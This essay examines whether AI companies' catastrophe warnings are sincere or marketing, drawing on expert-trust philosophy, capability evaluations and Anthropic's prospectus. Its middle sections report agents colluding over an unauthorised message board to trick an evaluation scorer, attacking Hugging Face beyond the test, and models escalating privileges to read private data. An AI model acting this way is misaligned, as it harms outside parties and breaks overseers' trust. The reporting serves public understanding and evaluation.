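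Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the president and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the race to build AI smarter than people is likely to kill us all. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website, they respond to the charge that such warnings are marketing. They write that executives may be creating hype, or may want to look like the "good guys" to worried legislators, but that neither motive bears on "the facts about how smart machines would behave". They say people have to study AI to find out whether it is dangerous.

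They consider some of the executives two-faced, but they find it very strange to conclude from "the heads of these labs are liars" that AI could not possibly be a severe threat.

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings help sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share sales, so they need investors to believe that their technology is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer some work emails. But he accepts that the risks can also be real.

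Soares and Yudkowsky would set aside the question of motive. Serazio answers it, and a reader who agrees can explain why the warnings are so common, but Serazio leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

### The genetic fallacy

Judging a claim true or false by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a roofer who wants to sell a homeowner a new roof tells her that her current one is about to leak. She would be wrong to conclude from his motive that the roof is sound, but also unwise to buy a new one on his word alone, so she should have someone else inspect it.

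The roofer's motive can make his statement worthless as evidence. If a neighbour tells the homeowner that the roofer says the same thing to everybody, she should go back to whatever she thought about the roof before he called, with no reason to think it any sounder.

Proving that a developer has a commercial motive may remove a reason to believe that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that AI is safe. Anyone worried about AI on other grounds should stay as worried as before.

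Soares and Yudkowsky are right that a danger is no more or less real because talking about it is profitable. But the profit affects how much a listener can learn from a warning, so they go too far if they mean that listeners can ignore motives. They concede that we can learn "a little about how much to trust the CEOs" from their motives, and this matters a great deal to someone who has only the CEOs' word to go on.

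### What a novice can use instead

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. His "novice" has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. Telling a novice to examine the technology is like telling a juror to repeat a DNA test. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that such a person might still have:

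- the arguments each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people who know the field, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice has difficulty using the arguments because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell from his own knowledge whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this inference requires care, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is.

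Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient should therefore discount a favourable study that a drug company paid for, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug doesn't work just because of who funded the study.

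Philip Ball complains in Prospect that journalists showed little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. On Goldman's account this is a fair complaint, because a listener who cannot test a claim can still ask about its source. *Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical paper on relying on experts, adds a sensible limit. When experts' interests differ from ours, it treats deception as a possibility to take seriously, without assuming that it has happened.

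Goldman's test also compares the two experts. A reader who trusts Amodei less because Anthropic sells AI should trust Andreessen less for the same reason, since his firm invests in AI start-ups. If both have something to gain, their interests may not help the reader choose between them.

### Claims that outsiders can check

Goldman's novice can sometimes escape his predicament, because anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today can only guess whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Access can help as well as time, since independent testers can check a company's claims about an unreleased model if the company lets them use it.

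This largely reconciles Goldman with Soares and Yudkowsky. Once somebody independent has checked a claim, the motives of the person who made it hardly matter. Until then, listeners depend on the speaker, and his motives are part of the evidence. One company can therefore deserve different treatment for different warnings:

| Warning | Who can check it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model can break into computer networks | Testers with access to the model | Before or soon after its release |
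| A developer's agents attacked another company | The victim, and investigators with the records | Within weeks |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet | Testers with realistic, well-defended networks, in part | By September 2027, on Amodei's timescale |
| AI could cause human extinction | Nobody directly | No date at which anyone could confirm it |

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

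On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap forward in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It considered the model so dangerous that it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. Whether holding the model back helped or hurt Anthropic's business has no bearing on what the model can do.

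The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to Anthropic's model. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, its task was "not to judge Anthropic’s motives" but to find out whether the model was a real step up. The institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare this one with earlier ones.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on tests in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

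The other kind simulates an attack on a whole network. One simulation has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete another simulation, which focused on industrial equipment.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The institute had estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace, but it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New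 Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

These simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

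*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared Anthropic's claims with all the public evidence Epoch could find. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit weaknesses. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploitation.

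The claim about finding weaknesses is harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious weaknesses were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the increase could have come from more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The library's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found weaknesses any better than earlier tools.

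Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of Anthropic's model were not just hype, though it could not confirm a big jump in every respect. People can accept that conclusion whether they think the company is greedy or public-spirited. Anthropic's motive would matter for a claim that nobody had tested, such as one about well-defended networks.

The testers' independence matters too. 24sata's *Zašto nam tech divovi govore da će nas AI sve pobiti?*, a Croatian summary of an analysis by the Guardian journalist Aisha Down, points out that bodies such as the AI Security Institute have close links to the industry, receive money from it and cannot force developers to hand over their models. The institute did publish the model's failures and the limits of its own tests, which is reassuring. But if testers need a company's permission, the company can choose which claims they test, and a good record on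 those claims may not extend to the rest.

### Checking the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, spoke about it before the developer did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from end to end, and that it did not know which model the agents used. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

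OpenAI said only afterwards that the agents were its own, so it cannot have invented the attack to advertise its models. Hugging Face had interests too, since customers may more easily forgive a breach by an unprecedented attacker. But it had its own records of more than 17,000 events and brought in outside specialists.

#### The critics' readings

In late July, John Thickstun of Cornell told the Hindustan Times that this was "primarily a public-relations story promoted by OpenAI". He considered it part of a campaign that began in 2019 with the announcement of GPT-2, an early language model. The newspaper added that the agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and were expected to look for ways into systems.

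Some security experts also blamed OpenAI's precautions, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying the agent might not have been able to "go rogue" if the test environment had been secure. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* calls the breach "extremely bad" but treats it as an example of poor security rather than of malign machines.

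Down thinks the coverage gave the false impression that a model had run wild. In 24sata's summary, she stresses that OpenAI had switched off safety mechanisms, set impossible tasks and run the model 1,200 times. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, she says the swarm was doing what it had been told to do, which was to pass a test. She also says a number of the industry's warnings seem to rest on a few incidents with "cherrypicked details".

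#### What the investigators found

A month after Thickstun's remarks, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a research non-profit, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

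About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Defense One (2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving.

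Down is therefore right that the agents were trying to get a good score. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But an agent can be trying to pass a test and still do serious wrong. OpenAI had asked for hacking only inside the test, and the agents attacked another company.

Thickstun could be right that OpenAI used the story to promote itself, since a company can gain from publicising something true. But the attack was real, and a reader who dismissed it in July because of OpenAI's motives would have underestimated it.

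The same goes for commentators on the other side. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which criticised people for ignoring the attack's implications, disclosed that its writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic. That was a reason for caution in July, but readers can now compare the column with the investigators' findings.

The investigation had limits that favour OpenAI. The investigators' agreement with the company let them examine the agents' behaviour but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, where the critics' case is strongest. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

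### From hacking to extinction

Independent evidence supports the claims that, in 2026, some AI models can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks and that agents have attacked a company without anyone asking them to. A forecast of extinction requires much more, because AI would have to defeat strong defences, resist people's attempts to stop it and find a way to kill on an enormous scale.

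Down doubts that today's AI makes much difference to the last of these. She argues in Formosa Deportiva that practical obstacles, rather than the difficulty of inventing new viruses, have prevented biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, sprayed botulism and anthrax around Tokyo but failed to cause mass deaths. This is a good objection to the idea that a chatbot could cause extinction now, but most of the warnings concern more capable systems that don't exist yet.

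Cotra draws a more worrying conclusion. Writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the July attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Her colleagues also examined the records behind her account of what the agents did, but her view of what may come next is a forecast, which readers can weigh like any other expert's opinion.

How much the confirmed claims should change someone's mind depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose two readers each started out thinking there was a 5 per cent chance that AI was heading for catastrophe, and a 90 per cent chance of seeing hacking this good if it was. The first thought there was an 80 per cent chance of seeing it even if AI was not heading for catastrophe, because computers are good at code. He should go from 5 to about 6 per cent. The second put that chance at only 30 per cent, because he thought language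 models were little more than autocomplete. He should go to about 14 per cent. So people who thought least of AI's abilities have the most reason to change their minds, but even they should remain far from certain.

The developers' track record says less about whether their warnings are true than it may seem to. Anthropic was right about much of what Mythos Preview could do, which is a reason to take its next statement about a model's abilities seriously. But predicting the fate of humanity takes different skills from describing a present system. Seismologists, for example, can measure an earthquake very accurately without being able to predict the next one.

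Waiting won't settle the matter either, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and we would learn little from surviving. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. Survival is 90 per cent likely on the first view and 99.9 per cent likely on the second, so if we survive the ten years, the reader's confidence in the more pessimistic expert should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

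We would learn more from testing the intermediate steps. The AI Security Institute plans to test models on simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time defences. If the models repeatedly failed, Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet would look less plausible. If they succeeded, one obstacle to a disaster much larger than the July attack would be weaker than many people had hoped, whatever Anthropic stood to gain from its warnings.

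## Do warnings of catastrophe help or harm the business?

Readers who trust the warnings and readers who call them advertising disagree about whether developers could expect to lose or gain money by issuing them. No published study seems to isolate the effect of the warnings on an AI company's share price, funding or sales, so the evidence is indirect. The evidence also differs between audiences, because a warning that hardly affects investors may alarm a government.

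### Investors

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They estimate what its shares would have returned that day without the news, and subtract this from what the shares did return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the shares normally move with the market. If a developer's shares kept doing better than expected after its warnings, investors would seem to like the warnings.

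Nobody could run this test on Anthropic or OpenAI before November 2026, because neither company had listed its shares. Google's parent company has traded publicly for years, but AI models are only one part of its business, so a remark by Hassabis about extinction would hardly affect its share price. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could substitute for share prices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's expected value in such markets fell by about 4 per cent on news of its third-quarter revenue. Researchers could check how the same markets moved after Amodei's essay of 12 September.

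Even now that Anthropic is listed, small effects of warnings on its share price will be hard to detect. On 24 November its shares fell 6.5 per cent while the Nasdaq index fell 1.5 per cent. If the shares normally move one for one with the index, other causes account for the remaining 5 percentage points. Suppose 5 per cent is typical daily noise and a warning moves the price by 1 per cent. Researchers would then need about (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 separate warnings to tell the effect from the noise. But 1 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $15 billion, so an effect too small to detect could still be a strong motive.

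### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before selling shares to the American public, became public on 26 October. According to an Associated Press report in Mint, 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which had gone public in June. Anthropic warned in its risk pages that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy.

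The law explains much of this. American companies must tell investors about the important risks of buying their shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue a company whose prospectus left out an important fact that it should have contained, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Xataka's *El folleto para salir a bolsa de Anthropic incluye 94 páginas* adds that a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list almost every risk.

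Anthropic would have had particular trouble leaving extinction out of its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. If the prospectus had omitted the risk, shareholders could later have asked why he had warned everyone else but not them.

The passage's main purpose is to protect Anthropic from lawsuits, and leaving it out would have been a legal risk, so it is neither an advertisement nor a confession. Suppose the probability that a company in Anthropic's position would include such a passage is 0.98 if the danger is real and 0.95 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, and a reader who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should raise that estimate to 10.3 per cent.

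The law does not dictate the wording, though. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had the same legal duty, so Anthropic evidently had some choice about how far to go.

#### What the number of pages means

Journalists made a lot of the length of the risk section. Their counts for Anthropic run from 93 to 97 pages, depending on what they include. Xataka compared it with other technology companies:

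| Company | Pages of risks | Share of the prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 94 | 23% |
| Uber | 48 | 13% |
| Spotify | 42 | 17% |
| SpaceX | 38 | 10% |

But the length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of its alarm. By Mills' count, Anthropic wrote the most about risks, at 69,800 words. Quantinuum came second with 50,400, though it makes quantum computers, which few people consider a catastrophic threat. Meta wrote 15,600. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Many of the risks Anthropic listed concern ordinary matters, such as keeping staff, depending on a few large customers and paying for computers.

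Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling its models as a mostly routine problem. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is some evidence against the advertising view, because if talk of extinction impressed investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to dwell on it in a document written for them.

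The founders' letter to shareholders fits the advertising view better. Risk disclosure rules do not require companies to include one. In it, the founders write that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". The product's danger and power appear in the same sentence, much as critics of criti-hype would expect. The founders then present Anthropic as existing largely to bring about AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

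Some of the admissions in the risk section are more useful than the sentence about humanity, because outsiders could check them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. One model found a password, made itself an administrator and read private details about a person. According to Anthropic, there was no sign that any of the models wanted anything except to complete the task it had been set.

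#### How investors responded

The warning did not prevent the largest share offering on record. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer by the fourth day of Anthropic's meetings with them, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They closed that day at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

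The gain disappeared within a week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reported that the shares closed at $81.91 on 24 November. Commentators in that article gave reasons unrelated to extinction, namely doubts about spending on AI and the large supply of new shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also mentioned two others, insider sales and competition from cheaper open-weight models, which users can download and adapt.

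The analysts who recommended the shares did not cite it either. According to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket*, they pointed to market size and business adoption. Canaccord, an investment bank, expected customers to start paying for AI from their labour budgets as AI moved from helping employees to doing the work itself. This resembles Amodei's forecast about office jobs much more than his warnings about losing control. It suggests that investors can get excited about what AI can do without being told it might kill people.

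In The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, analysts thought the disclosures might lead investors to pay less for the same expected profits in the near term, to make up for the risk. But James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would help in the long run because they showed that the managers knew about the dangers. Both effects are plausible, and they could cancel out.

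Anthropic's offering shows that a developer can repeat a warning of catastrophe in a legal document and still raise more money than any company before it, so any harm the warnings do with investors can't be ruinous. The offering's success doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because investors had heard them for years and would have taken them into account long before November. They might have paid more without the warnings, or less.

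Amodei also had a personal interest in the share price, because he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

### Business customers

Anthropic's sales have grown fast while its warnings have become more alarming. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900.

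This shows that the warnings did not drive most customers away, but not that they attracted any. Better models would increase sales and give the company more to worry about, so sales and warnings would rise together even if no customer read the warnings. Anthropic's strategy may also explain its sales. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

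Anyone who credits the warnings with Anthropic's revenue growth should also blame them when it slows. Figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) imply that revenue rose about 140 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47 per cent from the second to the third. The third quarter included the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz's simpler explanation is that customers disliked several of Anthropic's new models and OpenAI had released an impressive one.

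A better test would compare customers who had seen the warnings with similar customers who had not, or two companies that sold equally good models but talked about them differently. No one seems to have made either comparison.

There is some evidence that a reputation for caution attracts customers. Xataka notes that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that many customers choose it for its safety image. Xataka interprets each warning as also being an advertisement to banks or insurers hesitating between Anthropic and OpenAI.

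A bank mostly wants an AI model that won't leak its clients' data or delete its records. It may trust Anthropic more because the company talks so much about risk. But Anthropic might earn the same trust by publishing its test results without warning of extinction, so it is unclear how much the extinction warnings add to its reputation.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once, and if they don't believe them, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few stockholders.

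The example is funny because Ford would never do it, since buyers would choose another truck. If stockholders gain when an AI company does something similar, some difference between trucks and AI must turn the loss into a gain. Customers can't escape extinction by switching products, which would explain why the warnings lose AI companies few sales, but Newport also needs evidence that the warnings bring in money.

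### Two models held back

A company that withholds a product because it is dangerous may lose sales, so the decision may be better evidence than a speech. AI developers have withheld products for this reason at least twice, in very different circumstances.

#### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It released only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. These harms are much less severe than human extinction. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

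The decision cost OpenAI very little in sales, since it did not sell access to its language models until 2020. But it lost OpenAI some goodwill, because other researchers complained that they couldn't check the company's claims. Two computer science graduates published their own replica in August, before OpenAI had released the original.

Withholding GPT-2 brought it far more press coverage than most research models get. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, but nobody has shown that withholding the model influenced the investment. Microsoft had other possible reasons to invest, since the deal gave it a large customer for its cloud computers and OpenAI had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 that April.

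Alexander describes a struggle inside OpenAI in those years between a safety faction led by Amodei, who then worked there, and a business faction led by Brockman. Amodei constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. If holding models back had been a trick to raise money, one would expect the business faction to have pushed for it rather than the safety faction.

Even so, GPT-2 is weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing. An insincere company could easily have done the same.

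#### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had far more to lose when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Rob Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast called the decision costly. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later, and Wiblin thought a general release would probably push that figure into the hundreds of billions.

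A critic of Wiblin objected that this estimate had no stated basis and sounded like marketing to investors. He suggested that the model might not be ready, and that Anthropic might be publicising it anyway because it planned to sell shares. That motive is possible, because Anthropic was probably already preparing the share sale when it announced the model. It submitted its confidential draft prospectus less than two months later, on 1 June.

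The British government's tests are strong evidence that the model worked, but it might still have been too expensive to offer to everyone. Anthropic has since admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. A company short of computing power loses less by withholding a model that uses a lot of it, since it can use the same machines to run its other models for customers.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it limited the release because of the model's hacking skill, and that it may have given up near-term revenue by doing so. The company has a reason to present itself as responsible, but it could also be sued over a false statement in a prospectus.

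Whether the decision cost Anthropic money on balance depends on amounts that nobody outside the company knows. Suppose a general release would have brought in an extra $20 billion a year, and the restriction delayed it by two months. Anthropic would then have lost about $3.3 billion in sales. If the publicity raised its share price by 4 per cent, the company would have recovered about $3.1 billion of that when it sold $81.3 billion worth of shares in November. Wiblin is right if Anthropic lost more in sales than it gained from the higher share price; otherwise, his critic is.

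Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing in the meantime, reaching $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July, according to the Hindustan Times. Wiblin's figure of "hundreds of billions" now looks too high, at least in the short run, because customers had access to newer models by the summer. But this growth doesn't show how much faster sales would have grown with the model.

### Recruits and employees

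Developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, some of whom chose the field because they feared AI. A company that shares their fear should find it easier to hire them. This effect is hard to measure because the same people also receive very large salaries and stock awards.

A company that recruits people through its safety mission also has to live up to that mission. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic tells investors that employees who joined for this reason could lose trust in management if they think it is falling short. Coxon's resignation is an example. After working for the AI company that talks most about caution, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A company that had never mentioned extinction would have hired fewer people likely to resign over that risk.

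Warnings therefore probably help a developer recruit as long as its staff think it acts on them. Companies could get evidence on this by using their own records to compare how often candidates accept job offers before and after a prominent warning.

### The public and the courts

Americans have become more worried about AI, but not steadily. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The extinction statement came out between those surveys, but ChatGPT also became famous in those months. The share was still 50 per cent in June 2025, after two more years of warnings. These surveys were too early to measure how people reacted to the much louder warnings of 2026.

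The Zurich experiments are better evidence that warnings make people more afraid of catastrophe, but people who are more afraid won't necessarily use AI less or vote against it.

Developers need the public's cooperation most when they build data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI. Anthropic lists local opposition to data centres as a risk to its business, and the objections it describes concern the environment, land, water and scarce electricity. People can hold these objections without worrying about rogue AI, so the warnings probably don't cause most of this opposition. They could still make a local politician's job harder, since he has to defend a data centre built for companies that say their product might kill everyone.

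The warnings can harm the business more directly in court. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. What the developers knew matters in such a case, and their executives' warnings are an obvious place to look for proof. American courts don't treat a party's own statements as hearsay when the other side offers them in evidence, so the plaintiffs would not need the hearsay exception for statements against interest.

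The suit may fail, especially if the groups cannot show they have been harmed. But if an AI system causes a disaster, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an event.

### Governments

In June 2026, according to Xataka, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, worldwide. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic restored them in early July, after reworking their safeguards and agreeing to work more closely with the government on pre-release testing. Anthropic probably lost money while its best products were unavailable for several weeks.

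It is not clear how much Anthropic's own warnings contributed to this. But the company had spent the spring telling officials that its models were unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and could have foreseen that the officials might act on that information. The argument that such warnings are testimony against interest depends on losses of this kind.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was probably expensive too, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of warnings. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company tells investors that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere because of the dispute, whatever the courts decide. The government would have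 reacted the same way to a company that refused the same uses but had never mentioned extinction.

Developers could also gain if their warnings frighten governments. The Hindustan Times mentions a suspicion that Amodei called for regulation to hold back open-weight models in favour of the closed ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Anthropic has acknowledged that competition from open-weight models could push down its prices. If warnings led governments to restrict the most capable open-weight models, Anthropic could charge more. So far, the government has shut down Anthropic's models rather than open-weight ones.

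### Whether a slowdown would suit the companies

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in GZERO Media that companies have two commercial reasons to issue these warnings. Hype builds excitement before they sell shares, and a slower pace would help them because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres.

The second reason depends on developers acting together. A developer that cuts its spending alone will fall behind, but if all of them cut together, each keeps its place and saves money. Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion a year on their next models, and an agreement lets each spend $20 billion instead. Each would profit as long as slower progress reduced its annual sales by less than $20 billion. A shortage of computers would strengthen the motive, because machines that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers.

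The companies' finances give this some support. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases by the end of September, nearly all for computing. Even Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI projects. Mowshowitz also finds in the prospectus that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone, which is what Bremmer would predict.

But Anthropic was not short of cash when Amodei wrote his essay. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September, and only $69.8 billion of its commitments fell due within a year. A slowdown would not reduce its bills much, because some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. If sales grew more slowly, the company would be paying for computers it did not need.

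A slowdown would also threaten the growth that investors are paying for. Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion, about 40 times its sales over the past year, which makes sense only if investors expect that growth to be enormous. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. If a slowdown postponed all of Anthropic's expected profits by one year, and investors require a return of 10 per cent, the company would lose about 9 per cent of its value, or $136 billion. A two-year delay would cost it about $260 billion. A real slowdown would not postpone all profits, and less competition might raise them, but the savings from slowing down would have to be very large to make up for the lost value.

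Investors seem to think a slowdown would hurt Anthropic's business. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at StoneX, told The Straits Times that building data centres more slowly could hurt the company's development, its future revenue and therefore its valuation. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei was asking for limits on the process that, on this reading, his company's future depends on.

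Alexander's phrase "incredibly dumb" is a fairly good description of a plot by Anthropic to obtain a slowdown, since such a plot would have endangered the company's growth two months before it asked investors to pay for that growth. Bremmer's argument would be more convincing for a developer that could not pay its bills for the coming year and expected its competitors to keep to the agreement.

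## Did the beliefs come before the companies, and does conduct match them?

People can sincerely believe things that make them money, so whether warnings are profitable doesn't tell us whether the speakers mean them. Their past is more informative, because an executive who feared AI before he had any to sell did not invent the fear to sell AI. And if he thinks his product could kill everyone, his company should sometimes give up money because of that belief.

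### What the founders said early on

Alexander writes that the companies' leaders "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". This fits Altman best.

In March 2015, nine months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but unlikely to kill everyone. A machine could do so without hating anyone, he wrote, if it needed resources that people were using. He compared this to washing our hands, which kills bacteria although we wish them no harm.

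In his next post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman proposed a new US agency to watch for groups building such a machine. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review their code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He doubted this would prevent anything except accidental errors. The post came eight years before he proposed an AI agency to the Senate, so he cannot have thought of the idea to protect OpenAI's lead. The headline of a 2015 Dataconomy article, *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon*, suggests that others had called for AI regulation before him.

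Alexander's evidence for Amodei is weaker. On 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he joined a strategy discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI (2014) published a summary and an edited transcript. Alexander cites the discussion as the point when Amodei began to discuss the risk of AI destroying humanity. That is fair, but Amodei spent much of it doubting MIRI's account of the risk.

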